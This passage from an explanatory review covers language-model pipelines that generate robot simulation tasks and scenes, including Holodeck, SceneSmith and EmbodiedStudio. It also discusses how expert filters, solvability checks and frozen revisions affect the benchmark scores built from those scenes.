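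Success rates varied widely around this average. Nineteen of the 50 jointed-object tasks succeeded in every run, including opening a washing machine and spinning a globe. Opening a dispenser lid never succeeded, and opening the microwave door, a necessary step in heating soup, succeeded in only a quarter of runs. Repeated attempts can partly compensate for low success rates. If each run independently has a 0.25 probability of success, the chance of at least one success in eight runs is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%.

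The success rates cover only tasks whose supervision was correct, so they overstate the performance of the whole pipeline. If 88% of generated tasks are sound and 74.5% of runs on sound tasks succeed, about 65% of runs on newly generated tasks would produce the intended skill. Even that estimate may be too high, because none of the 50 tasks has more than four sub-tasks, and each extra sub-task adds a chance to fail.

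The task of opening a window halfway is on the list of errors because the window was already open at the start, yet it has a learning success rate of 1.0. Unfolding a chair is also on the list of errors and has a success rate of 0.5. The researchers may have corrected these tasks before measuring the rates, but the window task could also have scored 1.0 because the window started open.

To test the mix of algorithms, the researchers tried 12 randomly chosen jointed-object tasks with reinforcement learning alone. Learning failed completely on most of them, probably because random movements rarely gave the robot a firm hold on the moving part. Motion planning provides that hold, which leaves a much smaller problem for reinforcement learning.

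That is good evidence for combining the methods, but much weaker evidence that a language model should choose between them. In the prompt's examples, grasping always uses a ready-made action, while moving a joint or carrying an object always uses a reward. A programmer could write that rule in a few lines, and the experiment didn't compare GPT-4 with such a rule. GPT-4's choice would matter more for tasks that don't fit the pattern.

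Wang and colleagues also measured variety, comparing 106 generated tasks with four human-made benchmarks. RoboGen scored 0.284 on Self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the task descriptions share (lower is more varied), while the benchmarks scored 0.299 to 0.674. It scored 0.193 on one measure of similarity between images of the starting scenes, compared with 0.332 to 0.517 for the benchmarks. By these measures, the generated descriptions and scenes are at least as varied as the human-made ones, but neither score measures whether the tasks require different movements. The full list of 155 tasks includes three separate ones that amount to opening a trash can.

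### The same scheme for robot hands

A hand with several fingers has many more joints than a gripper, so trial and error must search far more combinations. *GenDexHand* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scheme to this problem with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 proposes the task and writes the scene file. The simulator renders the scene from three angles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks the images for mistakes. In one scene it recommended halving the size of a huge microwave, and in another it recommended moving a pen that was sticking through a laptop. Gemini only describes each change, and ordinary code does the arithmetic.

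Claude then splits the task and chooses between motion planning and reinforcement learning for each part. It also decides which joints may move. For example, the arm can stay still while the robot learns to grasp with its fingers. For each part that needs reinforcement learning, the model writes a reward and a separate function that returns success or failure. The prompt includes a warning against rewarding only success, for the reason shown in the microwave example. When a task has several stages, the model also receives the success criteria of the previous stage, so that each stage can start where the last one ended.

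The researchers compared four ways of learning on three tasks: opening a cabinet, picking up a bottle, and putting an apple into a bowl. Plain reinforcement learning with a generated reward had some success with the cabinet but failed at the other two. Splitting the tasks into parts helped only slightly. Freezing the joints that a sub-task didn't need brought moderate success with the bottle. Using motion planning for the arm and reinforcement learning for the fingers brought the largest gain. As in RoboGen's result with 12 tasks, the generated reward works much better when another method has already brought the robot into position.

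Chen and colleagues report an average improvement of 53.4% in success rate, presumably in percentage points, since a relative gain over a rate near zero would be enormous. In their introduction, they credit the improvement to repeatedly refining scenes and training guidance. But their experiment compares learning methods, on only three tasks, and doesn't compare corrected scenes with uncorrected ones, so the evidence that Gemini's corrections help comes mainly from the examples.

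People also have a larger role than the description "fully automated" suggests. One of the prompts for rewriting a reward has a slot for human feedback on the previous version, and adding a new type of hand still requires an expert. Very long tasks remain difficult, and policies trained on the generated rewards sometimes complete a task with unstable or jittery movements. A success check based only on the apple's final position would count those episodes as successes.

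## How is a scene built from a text description?

RoboGen's scenes contain a few objects around one task, and GPT-4 supplies a coordinate for each object. A furnished room is harder to build because dozens of objects have to fit without overlapping or blocking the door. Holodeck builds rooms and houses for AI2-THOR, a simulator of indoor environments. A user types a description, such as "apartment for a researcher with a cat", and GPT-4 answers a series of prompts about it. Each room takes about three minutes and costs about $0.20.

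### Holodeck's four modules

Yang and colleagues divide the work as follows:

1. **Floor and walls.** GPT-4 names each room, describes its materials and gives the coordinates of its four corners. Every room is a rectangle with sides of 3 to 8 metres.
2. **Doors and windows.** GPT-4 decides which rooms connect and describes the doors and windows. It can respond to details in the request, for example by widening the doors for a wheelchair user.
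3. **Objects.** GPT-4 lists the furniture and the small items on top of it, with a description and size for each piece of furniture, such as "multi-level cat tower, 60 × 60 × 180 (cm)". Holodeck then searches a library of 51,464 assets, most of them from Objaverse.
4. **Layout.** GPT-4 describes how the objects should relate to each other, and ordinary software finds positions for them.

The search in the third module gives each asset a score:

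score = 100V + T − 10S.

V measures how well pictures of the asset match GPT-4's description, T measures how closely the asset's written description agrees with GPT-4's, and S is the average difference in width, height and depth. A sofa that looks right loses points if its size is wrong. GPT-4V had already labelled each asset with its size, mass and front side, and with whether it belongs on the floor, a wall, the ceiling or another object.

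### Why the model gives relations and not coordinates

GPT-4 gives coordinates for the corners of a room but not for the furniture. Earlier systems had language models write every object's position as numbers, and the furniture often overlapped or stuck out through the walls. To place a nightstand this way, the model has to work out where the bed ends, add half the nightstand's width, and check the result against everything else in the room. It is much easier for the model to specify that a nightstand belongs beside a bed, and software can do the arithmetic.

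Holodeck has ten relations in five groups:

| Group | Relations | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Global | edge, middle | Close to a wall, or away from the walls |
| Distance | near, far | Between 50 and 150 cm from another object, or at least 150 cm |
| Position | in front of, side of, above, on top of | Where the object is relative to another |
| Alignment | center aligned | The two centres share an x or y coordinate |
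| Rotation | face to | The object faces the centre of another |

"Above" is for wall objects, such as a painting over a sofa, and "on top of" is for small items on furniture. AI2-THOR picks the exact spot for a small item at random.

Holodeck treats all ten relations as soft, so a layout may break some of them. The two hard rules are that objects must not collide and must stay inside the room. Holodeck leaves out any object it can't place without breaking a hard rule.

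### A bed and two nightstands

Suppose a bedroom is 4 metres wide and 3.5 metres deep, the bed is 1.6 by 2 metres, and each of two nightstands is 50 centimetres wide and 40 deep. GPT-4 might return these relations:

- bed: edge
- nightstand 1: edge; near the bed; side of the bed
- nightstand 2: edge; near the bed; side of the bed

Holodeck places the bed first, as the anchor, because it doesn't depend on any other object. It lays a grid over the floor and runs a depth-first search, choosing a position and one of four rotations for the bed, then positions for nightstand 1 and nightstand 2 in turn. When it completes a layout or can't place an object, it goes back and changes an earlier choice.

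Suppose the search first puts the bed in the back left corner, with its head against the back wall. Nightstand 1 fits against the same wall, just to the right of the bed. Their centres are 1.32 metres apart, so all three of nightstand 1's relations hold. (The prompt doesn't specify how to measure distance, so this example uses centres.) Nightstand 2 can't go to the left of the bed because it would stick through the wall. If it goes beyond nightstand 1, it is 1.74 metres from the bed and no longer near it. This layout satisfies six of the seven relations.

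Later, the search tries the bed in the middle of the back wall, which leaves 1.2 metres free on each side. With one nightstand on the left and one on the right, both are 1.32 metres from the bed, and all seven relations hold. The search runs for 30 seconds, and Holodeck keeps the layout that satisfies the most relations. "Edge" and "near" together put a nightstand on each side of the bed, though none of the seven relations requires it, because a second nightstand against the wall on the same side would be too far from the bed to count as near.

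To test this method, Yang and colleagues asked people to rank four layouts of the same objects. A layout scored 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and 1/4 for last. Holodeck's layouts averaged 0.706, while those with coordinates from GPT-4 averaged 0.364, no better than random placement without collisions (0.369). Lining up the furniture along the walls scored 0.645 and did as well as Holodeck in kitchens. People clearly preferred layouts based on relations to those based on coordinates, but much of that advantage may come from keeping furniture against the walls, which Holodeck's prompt describes as the most important constraint.

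### Human ratings and a navigation test

Yang and colleagues recruited 680 students for three studies, including the ranking above. In another, students compared Holodeck with ProcTHOR, the rule-based generator, on 120 pairs of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms. Both systems could use the same assets. Students preferred Holodeck in 59.8% of judgments on the choice of objects, 56.9% on layout and 64.4% overall. In the rest, they chose ProcTHOR or "equally good". They clearly preferred Holodeck, but they saw only images from above, which can't show whether a cupboard opens or a cup stands firmly.

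The remaining study covered 52 types of place, from bakeries to casinos. For 28 of them, Holodeck's ratings were higher than ProcTHOR's average for ordinary homes. Holodeck did worse on restaurants, which need complex layouts, and on places with unusual equipment, such as dental X-ray machines, which the object library lacked.

The navigation experiment tested whether the scenes were useful for training. A simulated robot had to find a named type of object, such as a piano, in ten scenes that two artists had built by hand: offices, daycares, music rooms, gyms and arcades. All the trained policies started from a policy already trained in ProcTHOR houses.

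| Training | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 3.7% |
| ProcTHOR houses only | 4.1% |
| Plus ProcTHOR scenes with objects chosen by Holodeck | 17.0% |
| Plus full Holodeck scenes | 20.4% |

Most of the improvement came from having the right objects. Holodeck's layouts added only 3.4 percentage points, and in gyms and arcades the policy did slightly better without them. A 20% success rate is still low. Navigation is an easy test of a scene in that the robot never has to pick anything up.

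### SceneSmith's three agents

In Holodeck, GPT-4 never gets a picture of the room it has furnished. Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues (2026), in *SceneSmith*, let the model look at its work and correct it. SceneSmith builds a scene in stages: the floor plan, the furniture, objects on walls, objects on ceilings, and finally the small objects that a robot might pick up. Three agents, all based on GPT-5.2, work on each stage:

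- The **designer** adds and moves objects. It can request images of the scene and check for collisions as it works.
- The **critic** scores the result from 0 to 10 on several criteria and suggests improvements, but can't edit the scene.
- The **orchestrator** decides whether to continue. It saves a copy of the scene after each review and returns to an earlier copy if the scores drop.

While furnishing a pharmacy, for example, the designer added objects that lowered the critic's score. The orchestrator restored the previous version and told the designer to try something else.

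The designer places objects by coordinates, the method that failed in Holodeck's experiment. But it sets each position relative to a surface, such as a shelf, and can look at the result and try again. It also has tools for common arrangements, such as snapping a chair to a table or dropping fruit into a bowl. Pfaff and colleagues noticed that the agents tend to choose round numbers, such as exactly 1 metre from a wall, so the system shifts objects by a random centimetre or so to make rooms look less tidy.

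SceneSmith makes most objects on demand. An image model draws the object, a second model cuts it out of the background, and a third turns the picture into a 3D shape. Software then approximates the shape with simple convex pieces for collisions, and a vision-language model estimates the mass and the material, which determines the friction. The system splits a request for a fruit bowl into a bowl and separate pieces of fruit, because a robot couldn't take an apple from a single fused object. As in Gen2Sim, objects with moving parts come from a ready-made library.

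### Removing overlaps and letting objects settle

The agents don't have to get the physics exactly right, because SceneSmith corrects the scene afterwards. It first removes overlaps by looking for new positions p that are as close as possible to the original positions p₀:

minimise ‖p − p₀‖², with d(i, j) ≥ 0.00001 m for every pair of objects i and j.

Here d is the gap between two objects, which is negative when they overlap. If two cups overlap by 4 millimetres, the solution moves each by about 2 millimetres, because this gives a smaller sum of squared distances (2² + 2² = 8) than moving one cup by 4 millimetres (4² = 16). Rotations stay fixed, since tilting an object could make it fall over in the next step.

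SceneSmith then turns on gravity in a physics simulator called Drake and lets the objects settle. It deletes furniture that tips over and small objects that fall to the floor.

Pfaff and colleagues tested SceneSmith on 179 descriptions of single rooms. Its rooms had 71.1 objects on average, compared with 11 to 23 for earlier systems, and 1.2% of its objects overlapped another by more than a millimetre, compared with 3% to 29% for the earlier systems. The researchers also simulated each scene for five seconds and counted an object as stable if it moved less than 1 centimetre and turned less than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). By this measure, 95.6% of SceneSmith's objects were stable, compared with 60.8% for the best earlier system and 31.9% for Holodeck. In a study, 205 participants judged SceneSmith's rooms more realistic in about 92% of comparisons.

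The test favours SceneSmith somewhat. SceneSmith had already let its scenes settle in Drake, the simulator used for the measurement, and deleted objects that fell. The earlier systems' scenes had no collision shapes or masses, so the researchers added these, giving every object the density of water. Still, the gap is large enough that SceneSmith's scenes are very probably more stable.

Even at 95.6% stability, about three of the 71 objects in a typical room move. In whole houses, SceneSmith's stability was 79.8%, so about 43 of 214 objects moved.

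The critic doesn't seem to be responsible for the stability. Without it, 96.1% of objects were stable and the cost fell by 70%. People found the rooms about equally realistic, although the rooms had 24% fewer objects.

### SAGE and the definition of stability

In *SAGE* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent builds the scene by choosing which tool to use next. After every addition, move or removal, a physics simulator tests whether the scene is still stable, and the system rejects changes that fail. In an experiment without the system's visual critic, adding this check raised stability from 80.3% to 99.6%.

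In the main comparison, SAGE's rooms had 48.2 objects on average, with 1.9% in collision and 99.9% stable. In Holodeck's rooms, 22.0% of objects were in collision and 63.8% were stable. Holodeck's stability figure is twice what Pfaff and colleagues measured, and one likely reason is that Xia and colleagues used a looser test, which counts an object as stable if it moves by up to 20 centimetres and turns by up to 8 degrees over 120 simulation steps. A cup could slide 15 centimetres across a table and still pass. Because the tests and the rooms differed, SAGE's 99.9% doesn't mean that its rooms are more stable than SceneSmith's.

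### EmbodiedStudio's authoring loop

Holodeck and SceneSmith are designed mainly to make a believable room. In *A Task-Driven Simulation Generation Platform for Embodied Learning and Evaluation*, Zhao and Yang (2026) start from what the robot has to do in the room. Their system, EmbodiedStudio, uses a coding agent to write the scene, the task, a check for whether the robot succeeded and, on request, a program for the robot.

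The agent looks for assets first in libraries of objects with working joints, then in general libraries and online. If it finds nothing suitable, it writes code that builds the object. It then compiles the scene, looks at images and physical measurements from the simulator, and edits its programs. A separate reviewer, which can't change any files, compares the result with the original request, and the agent can't deliver the scene until the reviewer approves it. In one kitchen, the reviewer noticed that a cabinet's trim was blocking the space for a jar. Tabletop scenes went through 3.5 revisions on average, and rooms 5.

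### Six systems and 50 requests

Zhao and Yang compared six systems on 50 requests: 20 for tabletops, 20 for single rooms and 10 for several rooms. Besides the four systems above, they tested LayoutVLM, which combines a vision-language model with numerical optimisation, and EmbodiedGen V2, another 2026 scene generator. All six used the same language model, gpt-6.1-sol. The scores run from 0 to 100:

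| System | Matches the request | Readiness | Physical stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holodeck | 23.2 | 11.4 | 60.8 |
| LayoutVLM | 51.9 | 22.9 | 43.6 |
| SAGE | 59.6 | 44.8 | 62.7 |
| EmbodiedGen V2 | 26.7 | 4.2 | 72.7 |
| SceneSmith | 74.3 | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| EmbodiedStudio | 97.6 | 98.4 | 79.8 |

Readiness measures whether the scene permits the task. Before scoring, the researchers fixed a list of yes-or-no conditions for each request, and the score is the percentage that the scene meets. The conditions cover free working space, supporting surfaces, the size and openings of containers, clear access, and moving parts, but don't involve a particular robot. A language model judged each scene three times, using images and measurements but not the name of the system that generated it.

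One request was to pack a screwdriver, a wrench and a tape measure into a toolbox and close it. SceneSmith's scene had all three tools and an open toolbox that could hold them, and it scored 94.8 for matching the request. But it scored 75 for readiness, because the box and its lid were a single rigid body that no robot could close. EmbodiedStudio's toolbox had a working hinge, and its lid could close with all the tools inside. Another task was to sweep up debris with a broom and dustpan. SAGE's dustpan was shaped like a frying pan, with a raised rim that would keep the debris out.

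A stability test would not detect either fault. If anything, a lid fused to its box is more stable than a hinged one. EmbodiedGen V2 had the second-highest stability score but the lowest readiness. Its scenes were often not ready because the objects for the task were missing.

Stability tests also don't check whether the robot can reach the objects. *Sceniris* (Shang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compares its fast rule-based generator with 13 other placement methods, including those in GenSim, RoboGen, RoboTwin 2.0 and ProcTHOR, and lists only its own as checking reach during placement. A scripted expert can also reveal that an object is out of reach, but only after the pipeline has built the scene and tried the task.

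### How far to trust the readiness scores

Zhao and Yang designed both the readiness metric and the winning system, EmbodiedStudio. EmbodiedStudio's agent has instructions to build scenes around the needs of a task, which is almost exactly what readiness measures. Holodeck's prompts are for furnishing rooms and call for at least ten types of large object, which doesn't suit a request for an apple and a bowl on a table. SceneSmith ran in a configuration that retrieves objects from libraries, so the comparison doesn't test its ability to generate them on demand. SAGE kept its default limit of 15 tool calls.

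The same language model generated and scored the scenes. To test for bias, the researchers had a Gemini model score 60 of them, and it ranked the six systems in the same order on readiness. This makes bias in the original scores unlikely, but it doesn't resolve the objection about the metric, because Gemini used the same conditions.

In robot trials, the researchers obtained a completed demonstration for each of the 20 tabletop tasks, after an average of 15 attempts per task. This is some independent evidence that those scenes permit their tasks, although EmbodiedStudio's own checks determined which attempts succeeded. There are only a few examples for larger scenes, and in two of them the robot did not finish its task. In one of those, a robot sorting recyclables from two rooms delivered four of the eight items.

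The exact gap between 69 and 98 therefore doesn't mean much, but the individual faults are real. For example, a toolbox that can't close is useless for this task whichever metric is used.

### What a newer language model changes

Holodeck ran on the same language model as EmbodiedStudio, so an old model doesn't explain its low score. It produced nothing for eight of the 50 requests because its software couldn't parse the floor plan, and Zhao and Yang scored these as zero. Excluding them would raise its average readiness to about 13.5, still far below SceneSmith's, and its average stability to about 72, slightly above SceneSmith's.

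Pfaff and colleagues had already tried a similar upgrade, rerunning Holodeck with GPT-5.2 and leaving its prompts and tools unchanged. The rooms gained about five objects on average and had slightly fewer collisions, but the share of stable objects fell from 31.9% to 27.4%. The same change lowered the share of stable objects in HSM, another earlier system, from 45.2% to 36.7% and raised its collision rate from 20.6% to 31.8%. The newer model placed more objects in each room, but both pipelines still lacked a physics simulation to show which ones would fall.

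Simulator feedback can't explain the whole difference in readiness, though, because EmbodiedStudio scores almost as high without it. The difference probably depends more on what the model can specify. In EmbodiedStudio, the model can search for a toolbox with a hinge or write code to create one. With Holodeck's ten relations, it can place a toolbox on a workbench but can't specify that the lid has to close.

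## What must change when a generated task becomes a test?

A simulated toolbox that can't close does little harm in a training pipeline. The scripted expert fails to close it, the pipeline drops the scene, and the language model generates another. If the same toolbox ends up in a test, every policy fails to close it, however capable the policy is.

Now suppose that the toolbox can close, but the expert can't plan a path to the lid. Dropping this scene costs a training pipeline almost nothing, because it can generate plenty of easier toolboxes. Dropping it from a test may remove exactly the kind of scene on which a policy would fail. The same mistakes therefore have different costs:

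| Mistake | Cost in training | Cost in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a scene that no robot can solve | Wasted computing | A false failure for every policy |
| Discarding a scene that a robot could solve | Slightly less variety | A real failure may stay hidden |
| Keeping a scene that starts out solved | A useless demonstration | A false success for every policy |
| Changing a scene after seeing the result | Usually none, and often a better scene | Policies no longer face the same test |

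*Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) reports that five of its 200 test scenes started out solved. In these scenes, the success check passed after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful. The same five turned up in every evaluation, whichever policy was running. A robot that did nothing would have scored 2.5%, which matters when the policies rarely succeed. The researchers excluded these scenes and reported results over the other 195. Running every new scene once with a motionless robot would be an easy way to find such cases.

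Unsolvable scenes are much more common. *ScIntBench* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 scene generators on the same 30 room descriptions, with a list of 203 actions to try in the resulting scenes, such as opening a fridge or pushing a table. Seven generators produced scenes that supported none of the actions. The best, Claude Code, averaged 36.9% success, compared with 17.4% for Holodeck and 11.5% for SAGE. If someone tested a policy in these scenes without filtering them, the failure rate would mostly reflect the generator. A test therefore needs a way to remove unsolvable scenes, and most pipelines already have one in the scripted expert.

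### What the expert filter hides

*RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) has a language model write expert programs for two-armed robots and revise them after trial runs, much as AnyTask does. Each version runs ten times, and the loop ends when the program reaches a set success rate or still falls short after five revisions. The standard is strict because failed attempts and poor grasps in the data make the trained policy worse.

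RoboTwin's evaluation script uses its experts again to select which seeds are scored. This guarantees that every scored scene is solvable, but it also excludes solvable scenes that the expert fails to solve.

An invented example shows the effect. A pipeline generates 1,000 scenes, of which 800 are solvable, and the expert solves 600. The policy then attempts all 1,000:

| Scenes | Number | Policy failures |
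|---|---|---|
| The expert solves them | 600 | 60 (10%) |
| Solvable, but the expert fails | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Unsolvable | 200 | 200 (100%) |

Without a filter, the policy fails in 340 of 1,000 scenes, or 34%. On the solvable scenes, it fails in 140 of 800, or 17.5%, which is the figure the test should report. With the expert filter, it fails in 60 of 600, or 10%. The filter removes all 200 false failures, but also 80 of the 140 real ones.

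More generally, let c be the share of solvable scenes that the expert solves, a the policy's failure rate on those scenes, and b its failure rate on the other solvable scenes. Then

true failure rate = ca + (1 − c)b,

filtered failure rate = a,

hidden part = (1 − c)(b − a).

In the example, the hidden part is 0.25 × 0.3, or 7.5 percentage points. It is small if the expert solves nearly every scene, or if the scenes it fails on are no harder for the policy than the rest. Often they probably are harder, since crowded objects and awkward grasps cause trouble for both the expert and the policy. But the bias can also go the other way, because a motion planner may fail to find a collision-free path where a learned policy succeeds by nudging an object aside.

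The filter can also change which policy looks better. Suppose a second policy fails in 12% of the 600 scenes and 15% of the 200 that the expert misses. It fails in 102 of the 800 solvable scenes, or 12.75%, so it is clearly better than the first policy. But the first policy looks better on the filtered test, where it fails in 10% of scenes and the second fails in 12%.

### How many scenes real benchmarks discard

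Zhou and colleagues ran a policy called LingBot-VA on all 50 RoboTwin tasks. The script scored 2,060 episodes and skipped 968 seeds, about a third of those it tried, because the demonstration failed. (Most tasks ran twice over largely the same seeds, so there were fewer distinct seeds.) The share skipped varied widely between tasks. The script skipped no seeds for opening a laptop, but 272 to obtain 40 scored episodes of putting an object in a cabinet. The policy's 75% success rate on the cabinet task therefore covers only about one in eight of the seeds tried.

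Nobody can calculate from these numbers how often the policy would have failed on the skipped seeds, because the script doesn't run it on them. Many of those seeds may be unsolvable, and on at least one task most of the skipped demonstrations contained physics errors. But a benchmark that discards this many scenes should at least report how many it discarded next to the success rate.

The filter also depends on the robot. In automated data collection across the 50 tasks, Chen and colleagues report success rates of 78.8% for the Aloha-AgileX robot and 25.1% for the Piper. A filter based on the Piper's experts would discard about three-quarters of the attempts. The Piper's rate was 2.4% before the researchers gave the expert more grasps to choose from. Improving an expert thus changes which scenes enter the test, which can change the score of an unchanged policy.

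*RoboInF* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an even stricter filter. Its benchmark, built on RoboTwin, tests whether a policy follows detailed instructions, such as which arm to use or which way to go around a divider. Each starting scene comes with six to twelve instructions, and if the expert fails at any of them, the pipeline drops the whole scene without retrying it. The pipeline kept 566 of 1,006 scenes, with rates ranging from 89% for sorting blocks to 22% for placing a bottle.

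The bottle task has eight instructions per scene. If the expert's attempts were independent, an 83% success rate on each instruction would produce that result, since 0.83⁸ is about 0.22. The rule can therefore discard most scenes even when the expert is fairly good. The rule is still reasonable, because the benchmark compares different instructions from the same starting state, so all of them must be possible. The scores are good for that comparison, but they don't show how the policies would do on all 1,006 scenes.

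### Ways to recover solvable scenes

One remedy is to use several experts and keep a scene if any of them solves it. In the invented example, a second expert might solve 100 of the 200 solvable scenes that the first one missed. If the policy fails in 40 of those 100, the measured failure rate rises from 10% to 100/700, or 14.3%. This works only if the experts fail on different scenes. Two planners with the same list of grasps will tend to fail to grasp the same objects.

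Longer planning, a wider choice of grasps and repeated attempts can also help. The Piper's improvement came from the wider choice of grasps, although the same change did not help the Franka and UR5 arms. Repeated attempts should recover some scenes in RoboTwin, because Zhou and colleagues found that a demonstration can succeed in one run and fail in the next on the same seed.

The policy itself can also show that a scene is solvable. In the example, it succeeds in 120 of the 400 scenes that the expert can't solve, which leaves 280 unresolved. If k of these are solvable, the failure rate on solvable scenes is

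(60 + k) / (720 + k).

This gives 8.3% if none of the 280 is solvable and 34% if all are. Adding the policy's successes to the test without examining its failures would give 8.3%, which is even further from the true figure than the expert filter's 10%.

People can narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of the unresolved scenes. If they review 70 of the 280 and find that 20 are solvable, the best estimate of k is 80, which gives the correct 17.5%, and sampling error puts the rate at roughly 15% to 20%. A reviewer might look for obvious faults, such as a missing hinge, and then try to complete the task by teleoperation. Completing the task shows that it is solvable, but failing is weaker evidence that it isn't, because the operator may lack skill.

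Automated checks take less effort but prove less. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) has 8,000 cases in which something changes while the robot is working, such as an obstacle appearing or the target moving. Software checks that each scene is stable, objects are properly supported, and the change is visible. According to the paper, these checks don't show that a robot can still complete the task, and the human review of feasibility is unfinished.

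*RoboRecover* (2026), which tests recovery from mistakes, screens situations with policies instead of an expert. Four VLA models each attempt a situation five times, and the benchmark includes it only if between 10% and 90% of the attempts succeed. Every included situation is therefore solvable, and the test is good at separating policies of similar ability. But the rule removes the situations that all four models failed, which include the hardest solvable ones as well as the impossible ones. It also removes the easy situations, so the average score doesn't estimate how often a policy recovers in general.

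### Estimating a failure rate and finding a failure

Even a perfect solvability filter leaves open which solvable scenes belong in the test. The answer depends on what the test is for. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate three goals that engineers have when they test systems such as cars and aircraft in simulation. Applied to robot scenes, they are:

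- **Falsification:** find any scene x in which the system fails.
- **Most-likely failure analysis:** among the scenes with failures, find the one with the highest probability p(x).
- **Failure probability estimation:** calculate the average failure rate, with each scene weighted by p(x).

Here, p(x) is the probability of meeting scene x in real use, which engineers model from data or expert knowledge. The last two goals require this model, but falsification doesn't, because knocking over a cup in a solvable scene is a real failure however unusual the scene is.

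A language model's proposals don't supply p(x). The pipeline generates some scenes more often than others, but the frequencies depend on the prompt, the asset library and the filters. GenSim's prompt discourages repeats, whereas a robot in a warehouse might repeat one task all day. RoboGen chooses objects at random, so a rarely used object is as likely to appear as a door. The tasks may all be realistic, but their proportions don't match those in any particular kitchen or factory.

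Pfaff and colleagues, for example, tested a pick-and-place policy in 100 generated scenes, and it succeeded in 16%. Even if the simulation were perfect, this would not be a reliable estimate of the policy's success rate in someone's home, because it was measured only on those scenes.

Weighting can help if someone knows what the robot will actually do. In this invented example, the generated test contains far more pouring than the robot's real work:

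| Task | Share of test | Share of real work | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing objects | 40% | 80% | 5% |
| Opening drawers | 30% | 15% | 20% |
| Pouring | 30% | 5% | 60% |

The plain average over the test is 26%. Weighted by the robot's real work, it is 0.8 × 5% + 0.15 × 20% + 0.05 × 60%, or 10%. Both calculations use the same policy and episodes.

To make test results reflect real work, someone has to record or estimate the mix of real tasks, sort the generated scenes into the same categories, and run enough episodes in each. The mix within a category also matters, since a test full of light, wide drawers will underestimate the failure rate in a kitchen with stiff, narrow ones. In principle, each scene should have the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability in real work and q(x) is the probability that the pipeline generates it. But nobody knows q(x) for a chain of prompts,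 tools and filters, so broad categories are probably the best option available.

Weighting cannot account for scenes that never appear. If the asset library has no narrow drawers, or the expert filter removes them all, q(x) is zero for those scenes and there are no results to weight. The first example misses its 80 hidden failures for this reason.

In this respect, finding failures is easier than estimating a failure rate, because a search can concentrate on strange or difficult scenes without having to justify how often they appear. But the share of failures in such a search is not a failure rate, because the search favors scenes where failure is likely. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) also points out that falsification methods, which search for failures, tend to converge on a single one, such as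 the most severe or most likely. The two aims can be combined, as *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes that a method for estimating the failure probability also finds individual failures along the way.

The meaning of a test with no failures also depends on how the scenes were chosen. If a policy succeeds in 300 scenes drawn at random from p(x), its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If a language model chose the scenes, this limit applies only to scenes generated in the same way.

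### Why a test has to stay fixed

During training, it is normal for an agent to move a jar, widen a drawer or rewrite the success check until the expert succeeds. If developers keep making such changes after a policy has run, they may be fitting the test to the policy. If they generate new scenes for each policy, one policy may score higher only because its scenes were easier.

In EmbodiedStudio, Zhao and Yang separate building an environment from using it. The system compiles the scene, task and success check into a revision that nobody can edit afterwards. The revision fixes the geometry, the objects the task refers to, the scoring code, and the format of observations and actions. The robot's control program has its own revisions, so developers can change it without changing the test. If a scene program allows several layouts, the system compiles each one as a separate revision, which also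 lets developers keep training and test layouts apart.

A test must keep the same software as well as the same files, because the files can behave differently in new software. EmbodiedStudio ties each revision to a particular version of its own runtime code and Python environment. It also logs the physical state throughout each episode, so another program can recompute the score later. Before it delivers a test environment, a separate process reloads everything, resets the scene, takes a step and reproduces the scores from the logs.

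Fixing the seed alone may not make a test repeatable. Zhou and colleagues found that the LIBERO benchmark places fixtures with a random generator that the seed doesn't control, so they had to save the fixture positions to rebuild those scenes. In RoboTwin, the seed does fix the scene, but the demonstrations vary, so two evaluations can score different sets of seeds.

RLinf's *RoboTwin Evaluation*, the documentation for a system that trains and evaluates robot policies, describes a fixed list of seeds that solves that last problem. The list covers 22 tasks, with 150 to 320 seeds each, and every seed determines the starting scene and the instruction. Two policies can then be tested on identical scenes, provided the user runs the whole list. The default setting runs about 128 episodes, fewer than the 260 seeds for placing an empty cup. The list contains only "success seeds" that passed a filter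 beforehand, so the results are repeatable but always carry the filter's bias. The cabinet task, for which RoboTwin skipped so many seeds, is among four tasks that the system doesn't yet support.

A policy can succeed in one run and fail in another even when the scene is the same. In three runs of the can-and-basket task, LingBot-VA succeeded 23, 24 and 20 times out of 30. Across those runs, 15 of 37 seeds had at least one success and one failure. Several episodes per scene therefore give a better estimate of a policy's performance than one, especially when comparing two policies with similar scores.

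Freezing a test also preserves its mistakes, so a success check that wrongly rejects good episodes will reject them consistently. The remedy is to publish a corrected revision and rescore every policy's old episodes from their logs, instead of quietly editing the test. Guo and colleagues take a related precaution when building RoboInF. They lock the success checks first and then let the language model revise only the expert, so that it can't make the expert succeed by loosening the checks.

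### Scoring the generator instead of the policy

A fixed and solvable set of tasks may still be a poor test, so it would help to evaluate the set itself. In *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations*, Feng Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed the first broad framework for scoring the output of these pipelines, which measures quality, diversity and generalisation. (Tianxing Chen, who led the work on RoboTwin 2.0, is a different researcher.)

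The framework scores quality in two ways. For scene alignment, a model compares images of the scene with the task description and evaluates how realistic the scene is. For task completion, a vision-language model uses eight frames from a video of the pipeline's own solution to evaluate whether the robot finished. The framework repeats each evaluation and averages the results.

Diversity also has two measures. The first converts each task description into a vector e, with similar descriptions getting similar vectors, and calculates

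diversity = −(1/N) Σᵢ log(average of eᵢ · eⱼ over all j ≠ i),

where N is the number of tasks. A higher value means less similar descriptions. The second measure concerns movement. The researchers train a model to predict what the robot will observe next, using 10, 20 or 40 recorded episodes per task, and test it on all 40. If the prediction error is low after only 10 episodes, the movements are probably repetitive. If it starts high and falls with more data, they are more varied.

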